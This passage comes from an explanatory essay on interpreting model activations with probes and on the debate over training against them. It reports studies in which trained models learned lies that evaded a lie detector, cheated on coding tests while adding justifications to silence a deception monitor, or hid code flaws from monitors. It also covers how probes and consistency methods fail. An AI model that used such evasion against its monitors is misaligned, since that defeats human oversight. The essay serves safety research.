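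Comparing 24 points with 2 understates the difference, because the 24 points are movement in one direction and the 2 points are the whole distance between "raise" and "lower". These models changed their activations most effectively by changing what they wrote. Activations recorded while a model writes freely therefore partly reflect its choice of words. Recording activations on text that someone else wrote can limit that influence.

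## What happens when readings feed back into training

Training can change a model's activations a great deal, even though the model can barely change them on purpose. People who read activations usually want to act on what they find. If a probe indicates that a model is lying, for example, its developers will want to train the lying out of it. The second reply to the argument for activations is that developers who train on a probe's outputs may end up shaping activations to score well on the probe, just as raters shape written explanations.

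Suppose the salesman's manager in the earlier example starts reading the salesman's private notes and docks his pay whenever they look dishonest. The salesman might become more honest, or he might just write more careful notes. Developers who act on a reading face the same uncertainty, and the outcome depends partly on how they use the reading.

### Four uses of a reading

Suppose a probe turns a model's activations into a dishonesty score. The most direct way to use the score in training is to add it to the loss and differentiate through it. Backpropagation then computes how each activation would have to change to lower the score, so the score directly shapes the activations. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends research in this area in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), but he says that differentiating through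 the probe gives training strong signals about how to break it.

Developers can instead subtract the score from the reward in reinforcement learning. A simple version of this training changes each weight by

step size × (reward − average reward) × slope of the text's log-probability

Suppose a rater gives two replies one point each, and the probe's penalty takes half a point off one of them. The average reward is 0.75, so the reward minus the average is +0.25 for the reply without a penalty and −0.25 for the other. Training therefore makes the unpenalized reply more likely and the penalized one less likely. It would do the same if a person had deducted the half point, because the calculation doesn't include the probe's formula. The reward doesn't indicate which change in the activations would have avoided the penalty.

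A reading can also label data before training begins. Developers run the probe on existing replies, use its output to help decide which replies count as good, and train the model on the labeled replies. Finally, developers can keep the reading out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models.

All four uses are feedback, since a different probe could have led to a different model, but they vary widely in how precisely they can shape the model. If each activation has 4,000 numbers, differentiating through the probe gives up to 4,000 slopes for every token. A reward gives one number for a whole reply, and a label gives one preference for a pair of replies. Rejection gives one yes or no after the whole training run.

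### Rejecting finished models

Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that rejecting models that fail a test differs in kind from training on the test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on the wider debate, summarises his example. Developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one with the aims they intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

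Suppose developers could train 1,000 models, each from a randomly chosen idea. Of the 100 aligned models, 90 would pass, as would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. So if developers throw away every model that fails and train new ones until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, this takes between five and six attempts on average.

Now suppose that the training loss includes a penalty for failing the test, and that the test is "easy to satisfy", by which MacDermott means that every misaligned model that fails has weights very similar to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training then only has to make that small change to turn a failing model into a passing one. Nearly every model passes, and about 10% are aligned, the same share as without the test.

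Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

The odds before are 1 to 9. Rejection leaves the last fraction at 0.9/0.1 = 9, which makes the odds even. Training on the test pushes both chances toward 1, so the fraction falls to 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. The same formula covers some other cases:

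| Use of the test | Aligned before | Fraction | Aligned after passing | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject failures | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train on an easily satisfied test | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Reject failures on two independent tests | 10% | 81 | 90% | 11.1 |
| Reject failures on a weak test, with few aligned models | 1% | 2 | 2% | 2.2 |

The last row uses assumed pass rates of 90% for aligned models and 45% for misaligned ones. It is the most discouraging row because, if working ideas are rare and the test is poor, a developer who never trains on the test will still almost certainly end up with a misaligned model.

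One reply is that rejection is also a form of selection. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes a joke by the researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog blocks the gradient from reaching a model's chain of thought and says the chain of thought is no longer under optimisation pressure. Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. Mowshowitz agrees with Toad and thinks developers apply some of this pressure whenever information from a monitor affects any model in any way.

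Toad is right about MacDermott's example, since the misaligned models that survive are exactly the ones the test got wrong. But the example involves little selection. Picking one model out of five or six takes about as much information as the answers to two or three yes/no questions, while training with the test in the loss uses its result at every step. Rejection also only picks out models that happen to pass, without changing the ones that fail.

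Real developers, though, look at why a model failed, change something and try again, which is more like searching for whatever passes than picking ideas at random. OpenAI's researchers raised this worry about fixing flaws that a chain-of-thought monitor had found in their training tasks. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, they say the fixes could exert a very slight "evolutionary pressure" on the reasoning, but that they had found no evidence of it so far.

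A more serious objection is that the ideas are probably correlated. They come from the same field, often from the same few people, and mostly concern the same kind of network. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will always get one eventually, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time, the same as if they had not used the test.

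In this extreme case, developers would learn more by counting the failures. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If one model fails and the next passes, the two results cancel out and the chance returns to 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. Real cases presumably fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent ideas, so rejection should help, but less than the 50% suggests, and a long run of failures ought to worry developers even if the last model passes.

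Training on the test can also be the better choice if it makes more models aligned. The example assumes it doesn't, because the small change that passes the test is always available. If training on the test made 60% of models aligned, it would be better than rejection, even though the test could no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. Whether honest behaviour or evasion is easier to learn is an empirical question.

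### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this question in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a probe to label data. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful reply and a lie. In one example, a glitch has caused an app to recommend age-inappropriate content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the lie reports a 12% rise in use and says nothing unusual has happened.

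Cundy and Gleave assumed that ordinary raters prefer the lie unless something alerts them to it. To alert them, they fitted a linear probe to the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using the true labels for 5% of the examples. They then ran the probe on the other replies and assigned these rewards:

- 2 for a lie that the detector missed
- 1 for a truthful reply
- −1 for a lie that the detector caught

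The paper converts the rewards into simulated preferences with the formula that reward models use to predict raters' choices. An undetected lie is preferred to the truth 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the formula gives 12%, but the paper reports 5%, which corresponds to a reward gap of three points instead of two.

These preferences were the detector's only influence on training. In one method, GRPO, the model wrote its own replies and a reward model fitted to the preferences scored them. In the other, DPO, the model learned from the fixed pairs of replies and never tried out new ones. Researchers call this off-policy training. Afterwards, GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' replies contradicted the background information. Three of the trained models gave these results on the same 100 prompts:

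| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the trained model's rate of lying jumped to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. With DPO, the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

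With a detector that catches 57% of lies, a model that told lies like those in the collection would average 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 points, much less than the 1 point for telling the truth. Lying indiscriminately would score higher than telling the truth only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. So the model must have learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector misses, and nearly all of its replies did score below the detector's cutoff. The model had much less opportunity to learn this with DPO because it couldn't try different lies and see which ones scored well.

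The results also depended on a penalty for straying from the starting model. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, increasing this penalty moved the rate of lying toward zero, while weakening it enough raised the rate of undetected lies to about 90%. The earlier formula, in which training multiplies the probability of a text by e^(*r*/β), helps explain why the change can be so sharp. Suppose the starting model tells a certain kind of undetectable lie once in a million replies, and the lie scores one point higher than the truth. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the lie's odds by about 22,000, and it still makes up only 2% of replies. With β = 0.05, training multiplies them by about 485 million, and the lie makes up nearly all replies. Real training rescales the rewards and may stop early, so these numbers are only an illustration. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, the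 penalty made less difference, apparently because the reward model had been trained on too few successful lies to learn what they had in common.

The detector in this experiment always read the activations of the original model, both when it labelled the data and when Cundy and Gleave tested the result. They didn't report what it would have found in the trained model's own activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned to disguise them. The trained model learned to write text that, when the original model processed it, produced activations the detector classified as truthful. As in the earlier experiments with raters, training selected text for how an evaluator judged it, but here the evaluator was a probe attached to a frozen network.

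The evasion was also incomplete. Many of the lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored well above truthful replies, though still below the cutoff. A lower cutoff would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms. The model had learned to stay below this detector's cutoff, as we would expect from the definition of selection to persuade.

Cundy and Gleave used only one dataset and models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found no clear trend with size. Larger models could be better or worse, because detectors tend to be more accurate on them, but larger reward models might need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. With GRPO, a more capable reward model generally led to more lying for a given detector. The paper recommends detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, off-policy training, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest model, and held-out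 monitoring to check whether the model has adapted.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, had a more encouraging result. It used probes as a reward to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. One pair of probes found claims in the answers of Gemma 3 12B and estimated whether each was false. The model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct the suspicious ones. Two more probes scored its retractions and corrections, and these scores went into the reward.

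During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. The model in training therefore couldn't improve its score by representing the same text differently. It could still have learned to write text that fooled the probes, so to discourage strange wording, the frozen copy also scored whether each reply was clear and on topic.

The full system reduced the model's hallucinations by 58%, but training accounts for only part of that drop. Only ten points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from its corrections and retractions, and 35 came from inserting these into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. When the untrained model had the same monitor and inserted its own corrections, its hallucinations fell by roughly 31%.

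The probes also kept working on the trained model's activations. When the monitoring probes flagged a claim, they were right 85–88% of the time, and they caught 56–61% of false claims. The reward probes picked good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues concluded that in this case learning to correct errors was easier than learning to evade the probe, but said more training could change this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results and had also produced the labels used to train the probes. If Gemini and the probes shared a blind spot, the evaluation could have missed it, although the researchers also checked examples by hand.

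Reading a frozen copy can't fully explain the better result, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model. The two setups also had very different incentives. In Cundy and Gleave's, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth, so the rest of the reward favoured the lying that the detector was supposed to discourage. Goodfire's reward gave the model no separate reason to hallucinate, and a model that didn't know a fact could always retract the claim.

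Research on chains of thought supports the same conclusion. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues, who divided reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning. When the two parts conflicted, training made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. This suggests that before using a reading in training, developers should ask what the model would gain by evading it.

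*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studied a case where the conflict arose more naturally. Models learning to program could pass their tests by writing the expected answers directly into the code. When training penalised them for setting off a deception detector, the models sometimes kept cheating and added a justification that stopped the detector from firing. But training reliably produced honest models when the penalty was large enough and the pull toward the starting model was strong enough. A strong pull toward the starting model had also reduced lying in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

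The same study found that activations can also shift during training so that an existing probe misses what it was built to find, even when the training doesn't penalise the model for being caught.

A probe can fail after training even though the information it was reading is still there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) measured how often probes scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 50% is guessing. Probes fitted only on contexts where models answered honestly scored near zero once the models were answering deceptively, so reversing their verdicts would have made them almost perfect. Probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 100%, even for a model that had learned through reward to answer falsely in every deceptive trial. This resembles Gemma's opposite day, when the reading reversed without any training. A developer who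 saw only the failed probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide what it knew, even though a probe fitted on better-chosen examples would have recovered the information.

### The dispute over training on internals

Mowshowitz's "most forbidden technique" is training an AI using interpretability. Developers can use interpretability tools to study the method an AI uses to produce an output. He says they should train only on the output, never on the method or on what the tools find, because they rely on the tools to discover misbehaviour. He argues that training on the findings would teach the AI to defeat the tools, leaving developers unable to see misbehaviour when they most need to. He quotes a 2022 warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

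Yudkowsky's full claim is less absolute than this sentence. He says that such training partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Mowshowitz also describes a sequence in which a model under a little pressure learns to stop cheating, and under much more pressure learns to cheat without getting caught. He thinks fooling the monitor is harder to learn but works better in the end. If he is right, longer training could still go wrong after a short experiment looked reassuring.

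His main evidence was OpenAI's experiment with penalised chains of thought, and the accident at Google later supported the same conclusion, but both concerned written reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a comment by Josh Levy on OpenAI's experiment. Levy pointed out that the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its edits to the code, so the model could keep cheating and avoid the penalty by changing what it wrote about it. If the monitor had seen the edits too, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising both.

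Nanda thinks researchers should find out whether training on internals is safe for the most advanced models, because activations might let developers specify things they can't specify through behaviour alone, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it knew someone was watching. By convention, developers may train on behaviour but not on chains of thought or activations. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for this distinction, since all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want.

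A commenter on his post made the boundary look even less clear by comparing probes to ordinary reward models. A reward model usually computes its score by applying a linear formula to a network's last layer, much as a probe does, and developers have trained language models on such scores for years. The comparison is imperfect because the reward model is a separate network that reads finished text. Rewards based on a frozen copy, like Goodfire's, resemble a reward model more closely than differentiating through a probe does.

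Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that the rule exists for a principled reason, to keep a held-out detector. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought, and if that becomes unreliable too, they can check the activations behind it. If they train on activations, they may have nothing deeper to check. Bad readings might then disappear because the model has improved or because its activations have become misleading. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any technique that seems useful unless someone shows that it causes concealment, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

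Nanda answered that "held-out detector" could mean many things. If linear probes stop working, more complicated probes, probes for other concepts, or language models trained to interpret activations might still work. He also doubts there is much to lose at present, because he doesn't yet trust any lie detector. That would be a good reason to experiment now, but not to use up tools that might become reliable later.

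Nanda worries more about repeatedly retraining a probe during training than about using a frozen one. After training against a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new one to the finished model. If they keep updating the probe and training against each version, he expects the model eventually to become hard to probe at all. Another commenter objected that a model that has escaped one linear probe may keep moving the information to places where a new linear probe can find it. Nanda says he isn't sure his intuitions are right and that these are questions for experiments.

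Goodfire co-founder Thomas McGrath makes a similar case in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), arguing that developers could use one set of interpretability techniques in training and another in testing. Tools used in training run constantly, so they have to use little compute, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. He admits that using interpretability for both creates a tension, and that no one has tested his solution properly. Both sets of tools may also rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information, which would limit how independent the test could be. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because it develops methods for using interpretability in training.

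How much a second test helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first test's. In MacDermott's example, half the models that pass one 90% accurate test are aligned. Rejecting those that fail a second, equally accurate test raises this to 90% if the tests' errors are independent, but leaves it at 50% if both tests always make the same errors. If developers train on the first test and the second misses the same problems, passing the second is very little evidence that a model is aligned. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends choosing which measures to train on and which to save for evaluation based on how closely their failures are related.

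Some of these measures may also be hard to evade together. The same essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude to hide flaws in computer code from monitors. The model could use its reasoning to succeed more often against a monitor that was given only the code, or against one that was also given the reasoning. When it had to evade both, it could no longer benefit from reasoning without alerting the second monitor. This is evidence for using several measures, but neither monitor read activations.

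### Separating beliefs from reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies how ideas from the brain might apply to AI safety, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about today's language models. He thinks training them on interpretability in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that evolution produced a version of this training that avoids the most obvious failure.

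His example is compassion. People feel bad when they see a friend suffer, and also when they learn that a friend far away is suffering. In the second case they don't see the suffering, so the brain's reward system must be responding to what they believe. In effect, it reads part of a learned model of the world and turns the reading into reward. Mowshowitz's argument implies that the brain should learn to stop representing suffering in any form that the reward system can read.

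Byrnes thinks this doesn't happen so directly because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Errors in prediction change beliefs, while reward changes desires. In a simplified version of his picture, a belief or plan is a list of numbers *b*, and the brain values it by

value = *v*·*b*

which has the same form as a linear probe without the constant. Suppose *b* = (1, 0) represents a friend in pain, *v* starts at (0, 0), and the reward is −1. If learning moves *v* halfway toward the value that would have predicted this reward, *v* becomes (−0.5, 0). The person now wants to avoid the friend's pain, but *b* is still (1, 0). Reward has changed how she feels about the belief without changing the belief.

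Byrnes writes that "the loop doesn't close", meaning that the reading affects the reward, but the reward doesn't directly change what the reading measures. But in a language model, training for reward can change any of the weights, including those that produce the activations a probe reads. The newer version of the Scientist AI relies on a related separation, in which training must never favour a system for the effects of its outputs.

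On 13 February 2026 Byrnes corrected his argument. If a system already has two deceptive plans and only one would set off a probe connected to its reward, learning from prediction errors wouldn't create or favour the undetected plan. But if the system happens to try that plan and escapes the penalty, reward will make it more likely to use the plan again. The system might also come to use the plan gradually, if partly successful versions earn a little more reward. The separation therefore protects the beliefs from direct editing, but reward can still select which available plans the system thinks about and carries out.

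Something like this happens to people. A man who feels guilty whenever he thinks about a sick relative may stop opening her letters. Reward has changed which letters he reads, and so what he will believe later, even though it hasn't changed what he believes about the letters he has already read. Byrnes warned about such indirect routes in the original post, and he says they help explain why human compassion is less reliable in practice than it seems in theory.

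He still considers this design much less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, because reward can't directly rewrite the learned structure in the beliefs. But nobody knows how to build a language model this way. Another commenter suggested applying interpretability-based rewards only to the weights responsible for desires, but noted that such weights may not exist. Developers might have to separate beliefs from desires from the start of training, which could make the model less capable.

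## How the reader's choices bring selection back

Even if developers never use a reading in training, a reader has to decide what to look for in the activations and where to look. The third reply to the argument for activations is that these decisions bring selection back, contrary to premise 4, which holds that reading activations adds no selection of its own.

A researcher's choices don't change the activations, but people consult a reading of them, such as a probe's score at one layer. If she would have kept a different probe had she found different results convincing, her reading was selected to persuade her.

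### What a reader has to pick

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model lied to a customer about a refund. She has to pick:

- the concept, which could be lying, saying something false or intending to mislead
- the labelled examples that define the concept for the probe
- the layer
- the token position, such as the last word of the reply
- the type of probe, which could be linear or something more flexible
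- the threshold above which a score counts as "deceptive"
- which results to report

With 40 layers, three token positions, two types of probe and two sets of examples, she has 480 probes to choose from before she sets any thresholds.

The choice of concept is easy to overlook because a probe returns a score even if nothing in the network corresponds to the concept. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that deception may be such a concept. Calling a model deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and aims, while interpretability mostly describes how a model computes. Sometimes the two descriptions match neatly. For example, some models have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal, so a reader can use it to tell whether the model is going to refuse. But when we say that a chess program knows one move is better than another, that knowledge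 may consist of the whole search through possible continuations, so a reader couldn't find it in any single step. If deception is like this, a probe trained on examples of it might detect only one ingredient, such as keeping track of what the user believes, which a model also needs to do to explain something clearly.

The choice of examples affects the result too. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) studied probes that estimate how likely a model's answer is to be right. The probes did best when another language model labelled the training answers as right or wrong, and worse when a program labelled them by comparing their wording with a reference answer. Prompts that asked for a moderate amount of reasoning generally weakened the probes, though the model's answers stayed just as accurate.

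### Forty chances of a false hit

Suppose the activations contain no information about lying, and the auditor tests a probe at each of 40 layers. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, so it finds a link 5% of the time when there is none. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

On average, two layers will seem to detect lying. If she reports only the best layer, her readers will think she had a 5% chance of getting such a result by luck, when the chance was 87%.

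Real layers are not independent, because in most language models each layer adds its output to the activation it received. Neighbouring layers therefore carry much of the same information, and a coincidence at layer 20 will probably also appear at layer 21. All the layers also process the same test sentences. If the 40 layers behaved like eight independent groups, the chance of a false hit would be 34%, and if they were all identical it would be 5%.

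However, the average number of false hits is two in all these cases, because each layer has a 5% chance of producing one. Correlation makes it less likely that there will be any false hits, but more likely that they will occur together. Five neighbouring layers that all seem to detect lying may therefore look like strong confirmation when a single coincidence produced all five results.

The auditor could correct for this by making each test stricter, with a false-positive rate of 5% divided by 40, or 0.125%. The chance of any false hit is then at most 5%, no matter how the layers are related. But the correction works only if she counts all her attempts. If she tried all 480 probes, she should have divided by 480, and someone who reads only her final report can't tell how many she tried.

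In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, after all its weights were replaced with random numbers. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative. Correcting for the number of tests should remove this finding too.

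### Whether the probe found the property or learned it

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help if the probe's accuracy is real but comes from the probe itself. A flexible enough probe can learn a task from its labelled examples and use the activations only to identify the words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They probed an early language model called ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and adjective. Then they made up a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, so that "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo couldn't have represented these labels, because the researchers had only just invented them. A probe could do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

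selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and found large differences between probes that seemed equally good:

| Type of probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units has the highest accuracy, 97.3%, but it learns meaningless labels almost as well. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

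The choice of layer raised the same issue. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), while the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Someone who picks the layer by accuracy will conclude that the first represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy is higher because individual words are easier to recognise there, which helps a probe that relies on memorising them.

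Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang compare them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. This comes close to the third reply, since the researcher who chooses the probe also has some influence on what it finds.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word the same label everywhere, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The control task therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. That paper proposed a different kind of control, but *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that the two criteria largely favour the same probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as the way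 to check a probe's accuracy.

A control task for a truth probe could randomly assign each city the label "true" or "false" and apply that label to every statement about the city. If the probe learned these labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels would be poor evidence that the model represents truth.

### Convincing findings from random networks

A selective probe may still be reading something that the network never learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights, and calculating

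*p* = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied this test to probes for whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The information was presumably already in the words, since a word like "awful" remains recognisable after passing through random layers.

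Another test used linear probes to predict places' map coordinates from their names. The vectors for the names alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random later layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. So the trained layers added some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

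Sparse autoencoders let researchers study activations without deciding in advance which concept to look for. These tools approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands, and a language model then describes each direction based on the texts that activate it. A person or a scoring program still has to judge whether the descriptions are good.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with up to 7 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored each description of a direction by how well a language model could use it to recognise the words that activated that direction. In many settings, descriptions of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. Directions in the random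 networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, but the score did not capture this difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. This hardly affected the usual scores. Interpretability was 0.87 for the partly random version and 0.90 for the normal one, matching single directions to known concepts was 0.69 and 0.72, and editing the model's behaviour was 0.73 and 0.72. The researchers also built artificial activations from directions they had chosen. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four kinds of autoencoder found only 7–9% of those directions, even though they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations.

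These results are the clearest evidence for the third reply. A random network has no beliefs, and no training has shaped its activations for anyone's benefit. If an account of what it represents looks convincing, that must be because of the input text, the tool and the person judging the result. A researcher who keeps only the directions with sensible descriptions can end up with a persuasive account of a network that has learned nothing.

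Even when researchers intervene on a network instead of only reading it, their choice of how to interpret its activations can determine the result in advance. In one such approach, they guess what algorithm the network uses and look for a map between its activations and the algorithm's steps. They then swap activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm if the map can be complicated enough. In one experiment, they got a 100% match for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false.

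### Looking for truth without labels

The choice of labelled examples matters most when people disagree or don't know the answer, because the probe is then trained on the labeller's opinions. Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels by using contrast-consistent search, a method that relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two texts from it, *x*⁺ ending in "Yes" and *x*⁻ ending in "No". A probe turns the activations for each text into a probability of truth, *p*(*x*⁺) and *p*(*x*⁻). The two probabilities should add up to one, so the method trains the probe to minimise the average of

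[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, would be zero for a probe that gave every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe for lacking confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, the method subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.

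Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can be. Let *h* be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. Its loss is

[*h* − *h*]² + min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0

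This probe answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", yet its loss is zero. One hundred yes/no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and every set can achieve zero loss, though the proof doesn't show that a linear probe could produce them all or that training would find them. The loss therefore can't single out the true answers. If the method finds truth, this is because truth happens to be the most prominent feature in those activations.

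Farquhar and colleagues then made other features more prominent. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search and two simpler label-free methods fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The simpler methods were separating the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, as were many of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search.

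In the next, more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her opinion of each one, which the researchers had chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text, rather than the opinion itself.

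In another experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic and always answered wrongly when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt never included her answer for the text being tested. Almost half of the probes trained by consistency search predicted her wrong answers on company texts and did well on other topics. Only the random starting values differed between probes, so a researcher who reran the method until the result looked right could choose between Alice's view and the correct answer without noticing.

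Even ordinary changes of wording affected the probes' accuracy. On questions about common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt asked for a literal reading. A researcher who knows the answers can choose that prompt for its accuracy, but the method was meant to work when the answers aren't known.

Known answers also enter the method when researchers choose which side of the direction is "true". The loss doesn't determine this, so they usually pick whichever side makes the probe more than 50% accurate. On 100 questions, a probe with random answers would average about 54% after this choice.

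Newer work suggests these problems remain. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when prompted for accuracy, including a probe trained on labelled examples of an easier task, comparing numbers. Combining several methods helped only sometimes.

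Consistency can still be useful when the right concept is already prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent and that a model can easily predict from one another, using the model's output probabilities and not its activations. On a task where models do better than people, it reached 80% accuracy, which matched training on correct labels and exceeded the 60% that human annotators reached. But it failed when the researchers decided that the best poems were those containing the word "sun", because the model had no basis for predicting this preference. Such methods find a concept that the model already has, and the reader must still check whether it is the one she wanted.

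### A reader trained on human labels

If consistency isn't enough, researchers have to go back to labels, which come from people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they interfere with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent this interference, so its developers want to read that representation from its internal computation.

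They add a second output, the reporter, which uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* takes what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. They differ only when the video misleads people:

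| Situation | Where the diamond is | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| Obvious theft | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft with a faked video | Gone | In the vault | Gone | In the vault |

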